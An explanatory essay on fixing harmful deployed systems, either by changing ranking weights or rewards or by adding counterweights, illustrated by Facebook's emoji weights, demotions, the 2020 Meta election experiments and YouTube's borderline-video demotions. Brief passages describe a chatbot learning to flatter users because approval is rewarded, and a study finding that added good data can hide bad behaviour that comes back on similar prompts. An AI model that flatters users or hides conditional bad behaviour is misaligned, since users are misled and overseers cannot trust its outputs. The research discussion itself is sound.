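# Changing the objective or adding a counterweight: two ways to repair a deployed system that causes harm

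## Two ways to repair a system that does harm

Social media feeds, video recommenders and chatbots are each built to maximize or minimize a number that their owner has chosen, called the system's objective. The software behind a feed predicts how likely a person is to like, share or comment on each post, combines these predictions into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. A feed's objective is usually some form of predicted engagement, which includes any action a user takes on an item, from a click to the seconds spent watching. The developers of a chatbot train it through many small adjustments that make highly rated answers more likely.

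A deployed system can cause harm while working exactly as its owner intended. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will favour posts that make people angry, if anger makes them react. A chatbot rewarded for users' approval may learn to flatter them. Neither case has a bug to fix, so the owner has two broad options. One is to change the objective, or the ranking or reward that implements it, for instance by no longer counting angry reactions. The other is to keep the objective and add a counterweight: content, signals, instructions or training examples that offset the harm. Examples include news posts in a feed full of partisan anger and a standing instruction to a chatbot not to flatter.

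"Objective" has several meanings inside technology companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, lists four things that "maximizing X" can refer to: a company-wide goal such as daily users or revenue; a target that a team pursues for six to twelve months; the figures used to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a feature launches; and the terms in the ranking formula itself. A company that stops counting angry reactions has changed the formula but may not have changed its company-wide goal. This is still a change of objective, since the formula decides what people see, but pursuing the same company goal may later move other parts of the formula in the old direction.

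### Who can make which repair

Usually only a system's owner can change its objective. Instagram's ranking formula runs on Meta's servers, and retraining a commercial chatbot requires access to the model and to whatever scores its answers. Many more people can add a counterweight. Users can follow different accounts, researchers and charities can write counter-messages, advertisers can buy space, and developers who build apps on someone else's language model can write the instructions given to the model.

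Outsiders can sometimes substitute their own objective for the owner's. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a browser extension that intercepted posts on Facebook, Reddit and X before they were displayed, then reordered them, removed some or added others. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, outsiders can run feeds with their own ranking, and *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. Anyone can also download an open-weight language model and retrain the copy. But these changes affect only the people who install the extension, choose the feed or use the copy. Everyone else keeps the owner's default, so an outsider who wants to act quickly on a popular feed will usually add a counterweight.

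### How a feed scores posts

When someone opens a feed, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) collected roughly 1,500 posts per request, according to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. A model then predicts the probability that the viewer will take each of several actions on each post, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability (p) by a weight (w) and adds the products to get the post's score, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ and so on. Posts with higher scores come first. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the same steps for LinkedIn's feed, which also applies some business rules to the finished list. Instagram's formula is also a weighted sum at its core, but the deployed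 version multiplies some groups of terms as well, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Baseline and Incremental*.

As Li and Gao point out, the predicted probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. X's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and the weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. The same release gave a report from a viewer a weight of −234, from which some people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, never counts of past reactions, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Because reports are so rare, they need a huge weight to have any effect.

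An owner can change a weight quickly. Instagram's scoring rule is a formula that engineers write, so they can add a term within hours through a configuration change and reverse it just as fast. It is harder to know what the new weight should be. Meta tunes Instagram's weights jointly against a few headline metrics, and Chen and colleagues point out that adding a term therefore changes the best setting for all the others.

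### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward, and it often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences between answers to estimate which answer they would prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed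 with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT and adds that the company combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. These weights play much the same role as the weights on likes and replies in a feed.

The objective is a loss to minimize in pretraining and fine-tuning, and a reward to maximize in reinforcement learning. Neither is quite what the developers care about. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the training loss a surrogate for performance on real tasks.

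### Where a counterweight can enter

A counterweight has to get into the system somewhere, and the point of entry decides what it can do.

- The pool of content. Anyone who publishes a post adds a candidate. It is a competing counterweight: it must win its place under the existing ranking, against the very posts it is there to offset.
- Reserved slots. The owner can give added content a place whatever its score. X already does this for other purposes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code, account suggestions go in at slot 6, a survey (when there is one) at slot 12, and advertisements after ranking has finished.
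- The user's history. Predictions lean heavily on what a person did before. On Instagram the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking. New viewing or new likes change the probabilities in the formula and leave its weights untouched. Buttons such as "see less like this" also let users steer a feed, though Cunningham and colleagues report that few people tend to use them.
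- The prompt. A language model answers on the basis of all the text in front of it, and that usually includes a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. A new instruction there changes the input while the trained model stays the same.
- The training data. Developers can add examples of the behaviour they want to the examples they already have.

Some real mechanisms have features of both repairs. X can raise the score of one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers toward the level of slots 15 to 16. Like a reserved slot, this is meant to get extra material into the feed, but it works by changing the ranking.

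### A ranking example

In this example, a feed counts a like as 1 and an angry reaction as 5, a ratio Facebook once used. The other numbers are invented. Post A has a 2% chance of a like from a given viewer and a 4% chance of an angry reaction, so it scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.22. Post B has an 8% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of an angry reaction, so it scores 0.08 × 1 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.105. The feed has ten slots. Four posts similar to A fill the top slots, and six harmless posts fill the rest. The harmless posts draw no anger and have a 4% to 9% chance of a like, so they score between 0.04 and 0.09.

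Suppose a charity floods the pool with B posts. Each scores 0.105, which is enough to beat the six harmless posts but not any A post. Six B posts replace the harmless posts in slots 5 to 10, and any more B posts don't get a slot. The four A posts stay where they were.

Suppose the owner reserves two slots for B posts. Eight slots remain for ranked posts, so the two with the lowest scores drop out. Those are again harmless posts, and all four A posts stay in the feed. The owner would have to reserve seven slots to push out even one A post. If the reserved slots are the top two, the A posts move down to slots 3 to 6, where people pay less attention. *Paper Skygest* found that the rate of likes and reposts depended strongly on how high a post appeared. Reserving slots below the A posts would not move them down at all.

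If the owner instead sets the weight on angry reactions to 0, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.08, so B now ranks above A. With no B posts in the pool, the six harmless posts move up and the A posts take the last four slots. Adding four posts that score above 0.02, such as B posts, pushes the A posts out of the feed. Changing the weights can therefore allow a counterweight to work when it could not before.

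A small change to the weight has much less effect. At a weight of 2, A still leads B by 0.10 to 0.09. They tie at a weight of about 1.7, and B leads only at lower weights.

The example assumes that the four A posts have four different authors. X scales down the scores of an author's posts after the first, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. If one person had written all four A posts, the third post's score would fall to about 0.096 and the fourth's to about 0.076, and B posts by other people would rank above both.

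It also assumes that a post's score does not depend on the other candidates. X's prediction model meets this assumption because it scores each candidate separately. Instagram's formula does not, because some of its terms credit a post for exceeding a typical level among the candidates for that request. A flood of mild B posts would lower the typical chance of an angry reaction, so if Instagram had such a term for anger, each A post would stand out more and could gain from the campaign against it.

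An owner can also change parts of a ranking other than the weights. A demotion cuts the score of items flagged by a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. In the example, a cut of more than about 52% would put an A post below a B post, provided the classifier flags the A post. The owner can also change the shape of the formula. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Reweighting the reactions did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to unreliable sources and posts linking to reliable ones, and sometimes widened it. Adding a gate, a rule that scales down the score of a post predicted to draw too few replies and quotes, did narrow the gap. Their explanation is that when a formula adds up predicted reactions, many likes can make up for a lack of replies, whatever the weights. Among posts in their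 data with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for the unreliable group and 46.4% for the reliable one. No live user saw the altered feeds, so the result is evidence about the mechanism more than about its effect on people. Still, the difference between reweighting and gating means that "they changed the objective" is too coarse a description of a repair.

### When the counterweight is training data

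In the feed, the two repairs are easy to tell apart. Adding B posts does not change the weights, which express the platform's judgments. Users' reactions to the added posts may later feed into the model that predicts reactions (LinkedIn, for one, updates its model daily), but that changes the predictions and not the weights. In training, the two repairs are harder to tell apart.

Take a model that learns from a set of examples, some of them bad, and add good examples until they make up a share s of the total. Training minimizes the average loss over the whole set, and *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) sets out the general rule for such mixtures: each source counts in proportion to its share. The loss becomes

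(1 − s) × old loss + s × new loss,

where the new loss is the loss on the good examples. Dividing the whole expression by 1 − s does not move its minimum, and it leaves the old loss plus s/(1 − s) times the new one. That is the old objective with an extra term. When good examples are a fifth of the data, the extra term has a weight of 0.25. At half the data the weight is 1, and at four fifths it is 4. A developer who adds examples and a developer who writes an extra term into the loss can end up minimizing the same quantity. The first is still a counterweight by name, because the developer supplied material and left the rule for scoring it alone, but the name marks a difference in what the developer did and not necessarily in what the model learns.

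How much the good examples help depends on where they appear. Suppose the training data contain one prompt with 100 answers, 20 bad and 80 good. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those proportions. A model that gives the bad answers a 20% chance has an average loss of about 0.50. If it gives them only 5%, the loss rises to about 0.64, because the added loss on the 20 bad answers outweighs the reduction on the other 80. So the best-fitting model still answers badly 20% of the time. Adding more good answers lowers this rate slowly, without bringing it to zero. A developer who keeps the 20 bad answers needs 1,980 good ones to get the rate down to 1%.

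Deleting the 20 bad answers would bring the best-fitting rate of bad answers to zero. A reward of 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one can also bring the rate to zero, because the average reward is highest when the model never answers badly, whatever the proportions in its earlier training data.

Suppose instead that the 20 bad answers all respond to requests for computer code, and the 80 good ones to questions about cooking and travel. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart fits the data best by answering every code request badly and everything else well. The total loss includes as many good examples as before, but they need not change the model's behaviour on code. Real models do not treat every prompt as a separate case, so good behaviour may spread from one kind to another. How far it spreads is a question for experiments. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing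 in good data can hide bad behaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the bad examples.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two repairs fairly, researchers have to measure their effects on the same harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom change attitudes like satisfaction or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. If one team measures harassment after changing a ranking and another measures polarization after adding news posts, the first repair may look more effective only because reported harassment is easier to change.

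The system has to be the same as well. In the ranking example, two reserved slots removed no A posts because the A posts were at the top of the feed. If they had been the four lowest-scoring posts, the same two slots would have removed two of them. The same counterweight can therefore look useless on one platform and quite effective on another.

Strength is harder to match. Setting the angry weight to 0 is about as far as an owner can go short of punishing anger, while reserving two slots out of ten is a modest addition, so we would learn little about the two kinds of repair from comparing those two. Cutting the weight from 5 to 2 would have reduced harm less than reserving seven slots. A researcher could adjust both repairs until they cut views of the harmful posts by the same amount, and then compare their side effects, such as lost time on the platform. The researcher could also adjust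 the repairs until a side effect is equal, and compare the reductions in harm.

Either way, someone has to measure the side effects for long enough. Facebook once removed some of its quality terms, which mark down things like clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have made the quality terms look bad for the company, although they benefited it in the long run.

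A trial on individual users also misses effects that appear only when a whole platform changes. Stray and colleagues say their design could not capture how creators would respond if every feed were ranked differently. This gap probably matters more for a changed objective than for a few added posts, because creators adapt to what ranks well, and a few added posts mostly leave that unchanged. With language models, the corresponding gap is untested prompts. A developer who has repaired a model's answers about code needs to know whether it still writes working code and how it behaves when a request resembles the old bad examples.

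## Facebook's feed: changed weights, demoted posts and added subscriptions

People have tried both repairs on Facebook's feed. Between 2017 and 2020, the company changed the weight of emoji reactions in a post's score several times and demoted posts it considered harmful. In 2018, an economist tried a counterweight by offering users subscriptions to news outlets with opposing political views. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, changed the ranking for thousands of volunteers and measured whether the volunteers became less hostile to the other party.

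### The weight on angry reactions

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking formula counted each of them as five likes. That year the company told the news site Mashable that they counted for "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed the real figure in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, which reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

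Facebook had a commercial reason for the high weight, because users were posting less and talking to each other less. Choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like", so engineers took it as a sign of a stronger response. The company also tended to set high weights on new features to get people to use them. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged users to press the angry button when they disliked something, although the formula treated this as a reason to show them more of it.

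By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had evidence that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. In July staff began to circulate a proposal to count each of several reactions as one like, or as nothing. A later version kept love and sad at four likes because they seemed safer. At the last minute the company decided against applying the change worldwide. According to a staff member's later account, Facebook was being cautious and chose not to treat some emotions as worth more than others.

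Facebook reversed its decision in 2020, after more research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The table shows the weights over the whole period, measured in likes.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, users were as active on Facebook as before.

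The lack of a downside is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. If each angry or love click had counted as five likes, the angry clicks would have equaled about 2.1 billion likes and the love clicks 55 billion, so angry clicks would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Removing those points probably made little difference to most posts and a large difference to a few, and those few were unusually likely to be harmful.

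The evidence for the benefit is thin, however. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions and do not describe how the data scientists measured them. Some of the improvement may also have come from other changes Facebook made in the same round. It raised the weight of love and sad reactions to two likes, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people used to push posts up the feed.

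Facebook also made a change of objective that seems to have made things worse. In 2018 it gave more weight to comments, replies and reshared posts, saying it wanted to encourage conversation between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that staff warned the change was making the platform angrier. Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage drew comments and reactions, and they shifted their posts toward it. A trial on a small group of users would probably not have revealed this shift.

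### Why halving a score did not work

While the emoji weights were high, Facebook was also demoting posts that its algorithms classified as bad. It could halve a post's score, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed, since the average score was a few hundred. But in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion.

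Suppose the other posts in a feed score 300 each. Halving a flagged post's score from 500 to 250 drops it below all of them. But if the flagged post scores 1,000,000,000, halving leaves it at 500,000,000, still at the top with more than 1.6 million times the score of the next post. Facebook would have had to halve the score 22 times, a cut of more than 99.99997%, to get it below 300.

Halving a post's score moves it below a rival only if the rival has more than half the post's original score. Even the modest lead of the A posts in the earlier ranking example would have survived a halving. The demotion therefore worked on posts with ordinary scores but failed on those the formula scored highest, which were also likely to reach the most people. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." "Civic" was the company's word for political content.

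Merrill and Oremus do not explain how a score could get so high. Weighting probabilities is unlikely to be enough, because a probability never exceeds 1. The formula presumably multiplied some terms together or included quantities with no upper limit. A fixed maximum score for flagged posts would have avoided the problem, because the limit would not depend on a post's original score.

Facebook did cap the weight on live video posts, at 60, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It had let that weight go as high as 600 to encourage live video, and according to an internal document, this led several low-quality videos to spread very fast. In April 2019, the company also began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where the demotion applied or what effect it had.

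### The dispute over the leaked documents

Critics objected to how the Washington Post reported this. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the headline made it look as if Facebook had singled out anger, when love and the other three reactions carried the same weight. Merrill and Oremus mention the equal weights near the top, but they turn to anger immediately, and Techdirt's writer missed this on a first reading. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts.

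These are good objections to the idea that Facebook set out to make people angry. They don't affect the finding that mattered for the repair, that equal weights had unequal results because angry reactions clustered on bad posts. Techdirt also wrongly reports in its rewrite that Facebook cut only the angry reaction's weight to four likes in 2018. Merrill and Oremus, who worked from the documents, report that the company cut all five reactions' weights.

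Oremus replied that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions become the status quo. Techdirt thought the article's own facts contradicted this, because Facebook had started adjusting the weights within a year. I would emphasize instead that the first adjustment was small and that the weight stayed at four for most of the time the company had evidence against it.

In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work against misinformation and abuse, raised a different problem, which is that outsiders can't easily tell an expert's analysis from a passing remark in the leaked documents. Most of the documents are posts and comments from Workplace, the company's internal social network, with the names redacted. Anyone there could write about anything, and many who did knew little about the subject and had no part in the decision.

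This is a reason to doubt the quotations about internal debate more than the weights. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever confirmed to the Post in 2021 that the weight on the angry reaction was still zero. The reported fall in misinformation is less certain, because nobody outside the company has published the analysis behind it.

### Subscriptions to opposing news outlets

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment that provides much better evidence about a counterweight. Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements and randomly assigned them to three groups. He invited one group to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times, and another to subscribe to up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The National Review. The control group received no offer.

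Users subscribed with a single click and were not paid to do so. Subscribing allowed the outlet's posts to appear in their feeds, but Facebook's algorithm, which then counted an angry reaction as four or five likes, still decided which of those posts they saw. The added posts were therefore a competing counterweight. Levy compared people offered outlets from the other side ("opposing" outlets) with people offered outlets from their own side ("friendly" outlets). At least one opposing outlet gained a subscription from 48% of the people offered them, compared with 59% for friendly outlets.

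A smaller group installed a browser extension that recorded what appeared in their feeds on a computer. Over the next two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 more posts from those outlets than the control group. A typical member of the control group saw 2,335 posts in that time, so the counterweight made up only about 1.3% of the feed. Even so, visits to the opposing outlets' websites rose by 79%, from 1.70 to 3.04 per person.

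About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Its main measure was affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Levy combined five questions into an index, which was 0.03 standard deviations lower among participants offered opposing outlets than among those offered friendly ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the difference was 0.06.

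On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 0.58 degrees among everyone who got the offer and by 0.96 among those who subscribed. The effect was small, though the treatment was too. Over the twenty years to 2016, the same gap had grown by between 3.83 and 10.52 degrees, depending on the survey sample. Participants' opinions on political issues did not change measurably. Levy suggests that they came to understand the other side's reasoning without finding it persuasive.

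The main weakness of these figures is that they compare two offers, and neither group had an untouched feed. Levy also compared each offer with the control group and found that the opposing outlets produced most of the difference. But 49% of the control group answered the second survey, compared with only 46% of each of the other groups, and when Levy accounted for the people who didn't answer, the range of possible effects included zero.

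Whether people choose to see opposing material may also matter. In an earlier experiment on Twitter, researchers paid people to follow automated accounts that reposted opinion leaders from the other side, and participants' views moved further away from that side. Levy's participants chose whether to subscribe and could ignore or drop an outlet, so those most likely to be annoyed by opposing news probably saw little of it.

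#### How the algorithm treated the new posts

People offered friendly outlets saw 64 extra posts in the two weeks, about twice as many as the 31 for opposing outlets. Levy split this gap into its causes by treating the number of posts a person sees from an outlet as a product:

posts seen = subscriptions × the outlet's share of the feed once subscribed × total posts viewed.

Levy calculated how many more opposing posts people would have seen if just one of these factors had matched its value for friendly outlets. The share of the feed, which Facebook's algorithm controls, accounted for the largest part of the gap, 39.7%. If we apply that percentage to the 33 missing posts, the algorithm held back about 13 of them. One of the four main findings listed in Levy (2021), the version in the *American Economic Review*, is that the algorithm was less likely to supply posts from opposing outlets even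 after people had subscribed to those outlets.

The rest of the gap arose because people subscribed to fewer opposing outlets and seem to have used Facebook less after being offered them. The evidence for the drop in use is weaker, but if it is real, a platform that maximizes engagement has a reason to filter out opposing news. An algorithm can show people less opposing news just by learning from their past clicks and friendships, and Levy does not claim that Facebook ranks posts by their politics. The algorithm's effect grew slightly over time, as we would expect if it was learning from how people responded.

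Levy found that the control group's feeds were no more one-sided than the outlets its members had chosen to follow. A ranking can only promote the posts available to it, so a fairer ranking would do little for someone who follows only outlets that share their views. Levy suggests that such people would also need encouragement to subscribe to other outlets.

Levy also estimated the effect of a larger counterweight. If people saw equal amounts of friendly and opposing news on Facebook, the gap in feelings would narrow by 3.94 degrees. This estimate doesn't account for the possibility that users might respond by moving to another platform.

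### The 2020 election experiments

Levy did not change the ranking, but in 2020 a group of academics was able to do so in a joint research project with Meta. From 24 September to 23 December they altered the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers in the United States, whom they surveyed before and after the election of 3 November. Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

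Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, removed the engagement objective by replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, which put the newest posts first. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Whether this counts as a repair depends on which harm the owner wants to reduce.

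Another experiment removed every reshared post from the feed. There was good reason to expect an effect, because Facebook's own researchers had written in a memo obtained by The Wall Street Journal that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, also found that sharing reliably predicted how many people saw a link, based on 130,448 widely circulated links from 2017 to 2022. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removing reshares greatly reduced political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. As a side effect, participants also lost good information and knew less about the news.

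In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that appeared to share the user's politics. They used the strongest demotion that did not leave some people with a nearly empty feed. Among the 23,377 users in the experiment, the treatment group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil content (2.81% of views instead of 3.15%) and less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55% instead of 0.76%), without a significant change in time spent on Facebook.

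The three changes affected the political mix of the feed quite differently. The figures in the first three rows come from Iyer, and those in the last row come from Nyhan and colleagues.

| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

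None of the experiments found a measurable effect on affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that their experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, less than the 0.03 that Levy found for an offer of subscriptions, so small samples do not explain the result. They also found no measurable effect on seven other measures of political attitudes, and no group of users in which the treatment clearly worked.

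The experiments differ in too many ways to show that a counterweight reduces polarization and a changed ranking does not. Two of the three rankings slightly reduced the amount of content from opposing sources, whereas Levy's subscriptions increased it. Demoting like-minded sources also increased it, by about seven percentage points, but most of that content was not about politics. For the median US user, political content and news each made up only about 7% of the feed. In Levy's experiment, the added content was news from well-known partisan outlets that participants had agreed to receive.

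The dates also matter, because Levy's experiment ran in the spring of 2018, while the later experiments took place during a bitter presidential campaign, when people heard about politics from many other places. Nyhan and colleagues note that their design could not measure the cumulative effects of years on Facebook, and they call for longer experiments. They also point out that showing people more like-minded content might increase polarization by more than showing them less of it would reduce it.

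Participants whose feeds demoted like-minded posts were more likely to react to or comment on the ones they still saw, and less likely to engage with the opposing posts they saw. In an ordinary engagement-based feed, this behaviour would train the prediction model to bring back more like-minded posts.

Demoting only hostile posts may work better. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, concluded that feed algorithms can affect polarization through the amount of antidemocratic and hostile partisan content they show. Much of what Nyhan and colleagues demoted was harmless material from friends who voted the same way. If only the hostile posts cause polarization, demoting everything else changes much of what people see but does very little to reduce polarization.

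### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook changed its ordinary ranking while the experiments were running. It introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Some slowed the spread of viral posts and others increased the moderation of inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used the ordinary ranking, so the experiment's baseline changed partway through.

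In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they counted views of links to trustworthy and untrustworthy news sites in the year around the experiment. The untrustworthy share fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the fall they found could account for a considerable part of that difference.

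A rough calculation suggests how much the measures widened the difference between the feeds. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59, a difference of 41%. If the measures lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the difference would have been 22%. If they worked only from election day, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the difference without them would have been about 32%. On both assumptions, the ranked feed still has a smaller untrustworthy share than the chronological one, but by a narrower margin.

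These numbers are only a guide because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with two or more reports against them. A surge of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case 24% is too low. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science*, which had published their paper, later ran the criticism with an editorial saying that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions.

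The criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it also limits what we can infer about polarization. The control group had a milder feed than Facebook normally provided, which may have made it harder to find a difference. Facebook also set the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, the month the experiments began. The academics therefore compared their alternatives with a ranking that the company had just repaired, and we can't infer from their results whether the formula of 2017 to 2019 had made people more hostile.

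The emergency measures also suggest that a company can substantially reduce exposure to untrustworthy news within days by changing the ranking for everyone. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the criticism's senior author, praised Facebook for the measures in a statement from University College Dublin. But the improvement in the data of Bagchi and colleagues ended in early March 2021. Some employees have said that Facebook withdrew the measures because it wanted to grow. Outsiders may not find out about such a reversal, since Facebook has never published the exact timing of most of the 63 changes.

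### How Facebook ranks posts now

Facebook still ranks posts from friends, groups and followed pages by their predicted value to each user, after leaving out posts flagged for breaking the platform's rules, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Meta also still uses demotions. Posts it predicts to be objectionable under its guidelines may rank lower. Posts that draw negative interactions may also rank lower, which is roughly the opposite of how the formula treated anger in 2017.

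A separate system now adds posts from accounts that the user does not follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, it predicts which posts the user is most likely to be interested in or engage with, based partly on what they recently followed or liked. In 2018, an outlet newly added through a counterweight like Levy's competed mainly with friends, other followed pages and advertisements. Today it would also compete with recommended posts from strangers, which the system picks to fit the user's existing tastes.

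## YouTube: demoted videos and altered watch histories

YouTube recommends videos mainly on its homepage and in an "up next" list beside the video that is playing. In 2019 the company changed its ranking so that it recommended fewer misleading videos. Three years later, academics without access to the ranking changed what YouTube recommended to several hundred volunteers by adding news videos to their watch histories.

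### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It left the videos online and expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site.

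Human raters first judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, each rated video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube then trains models to reproduce the raters' consensus, and these models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By January 2022, YouTube said it did not proactively recommend a borderline video unless the viewer subscribed to the channel. Unlike Facebook's halving of scores, this rule works however high a video would otherwise rank, but only if the models identify the video as borderline.

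Since 2017, YouTube had also been ranking "authoritative" sources, such as CNN, Fox News and the Guardian, higher in search results and the up-next list for news and information topics. As a third measure, it added a counterweight to videos on subjects prone to misinformation, such as vaccines. It placed panels of background information with links to other sources next to these videos, without changing how the videos ranked.

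By the autumn of 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce these recommendations, and it reported a 70% average drop in watch time. The figure covers only borderline and harmful videos watched in the United States through recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to, so it excludes viewing through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. It compares a 28-day average ending on 14 October 2019 with the level when the changes began in January.

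Suppose such recommendations had supplied 60 of every 100 minutes that Americans spent on borderline videos. A 70% drop in that recommended viewing would remove 42 minutes, so total viewing of borderline videos would fall by 42%, or by less if some people went looking for the videos themselves. YouTube's report does not include the actual split. A later YouTube brochure repeats the figure without the word "borderline", so the 70% drop appears to apply to all viewing of recommended videos from unfamiliar channels.

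The figure also depends on YouTube's own view of which videos count. Outsiders who want to check it have to use their own definition. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) trained their own classifier to recognize conspiracy videos and emulated a year of up-next recommendations from more than a thousand channels.

Buntain et al. (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, compared how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit before and after the January announcement, using mainstream media videos as a control. They weighed the effects on conspiracy videos against an increase in content from conspiracy-oriented channels. When YouTube demotes individual videos, followers of a channel can still share its other uploads.

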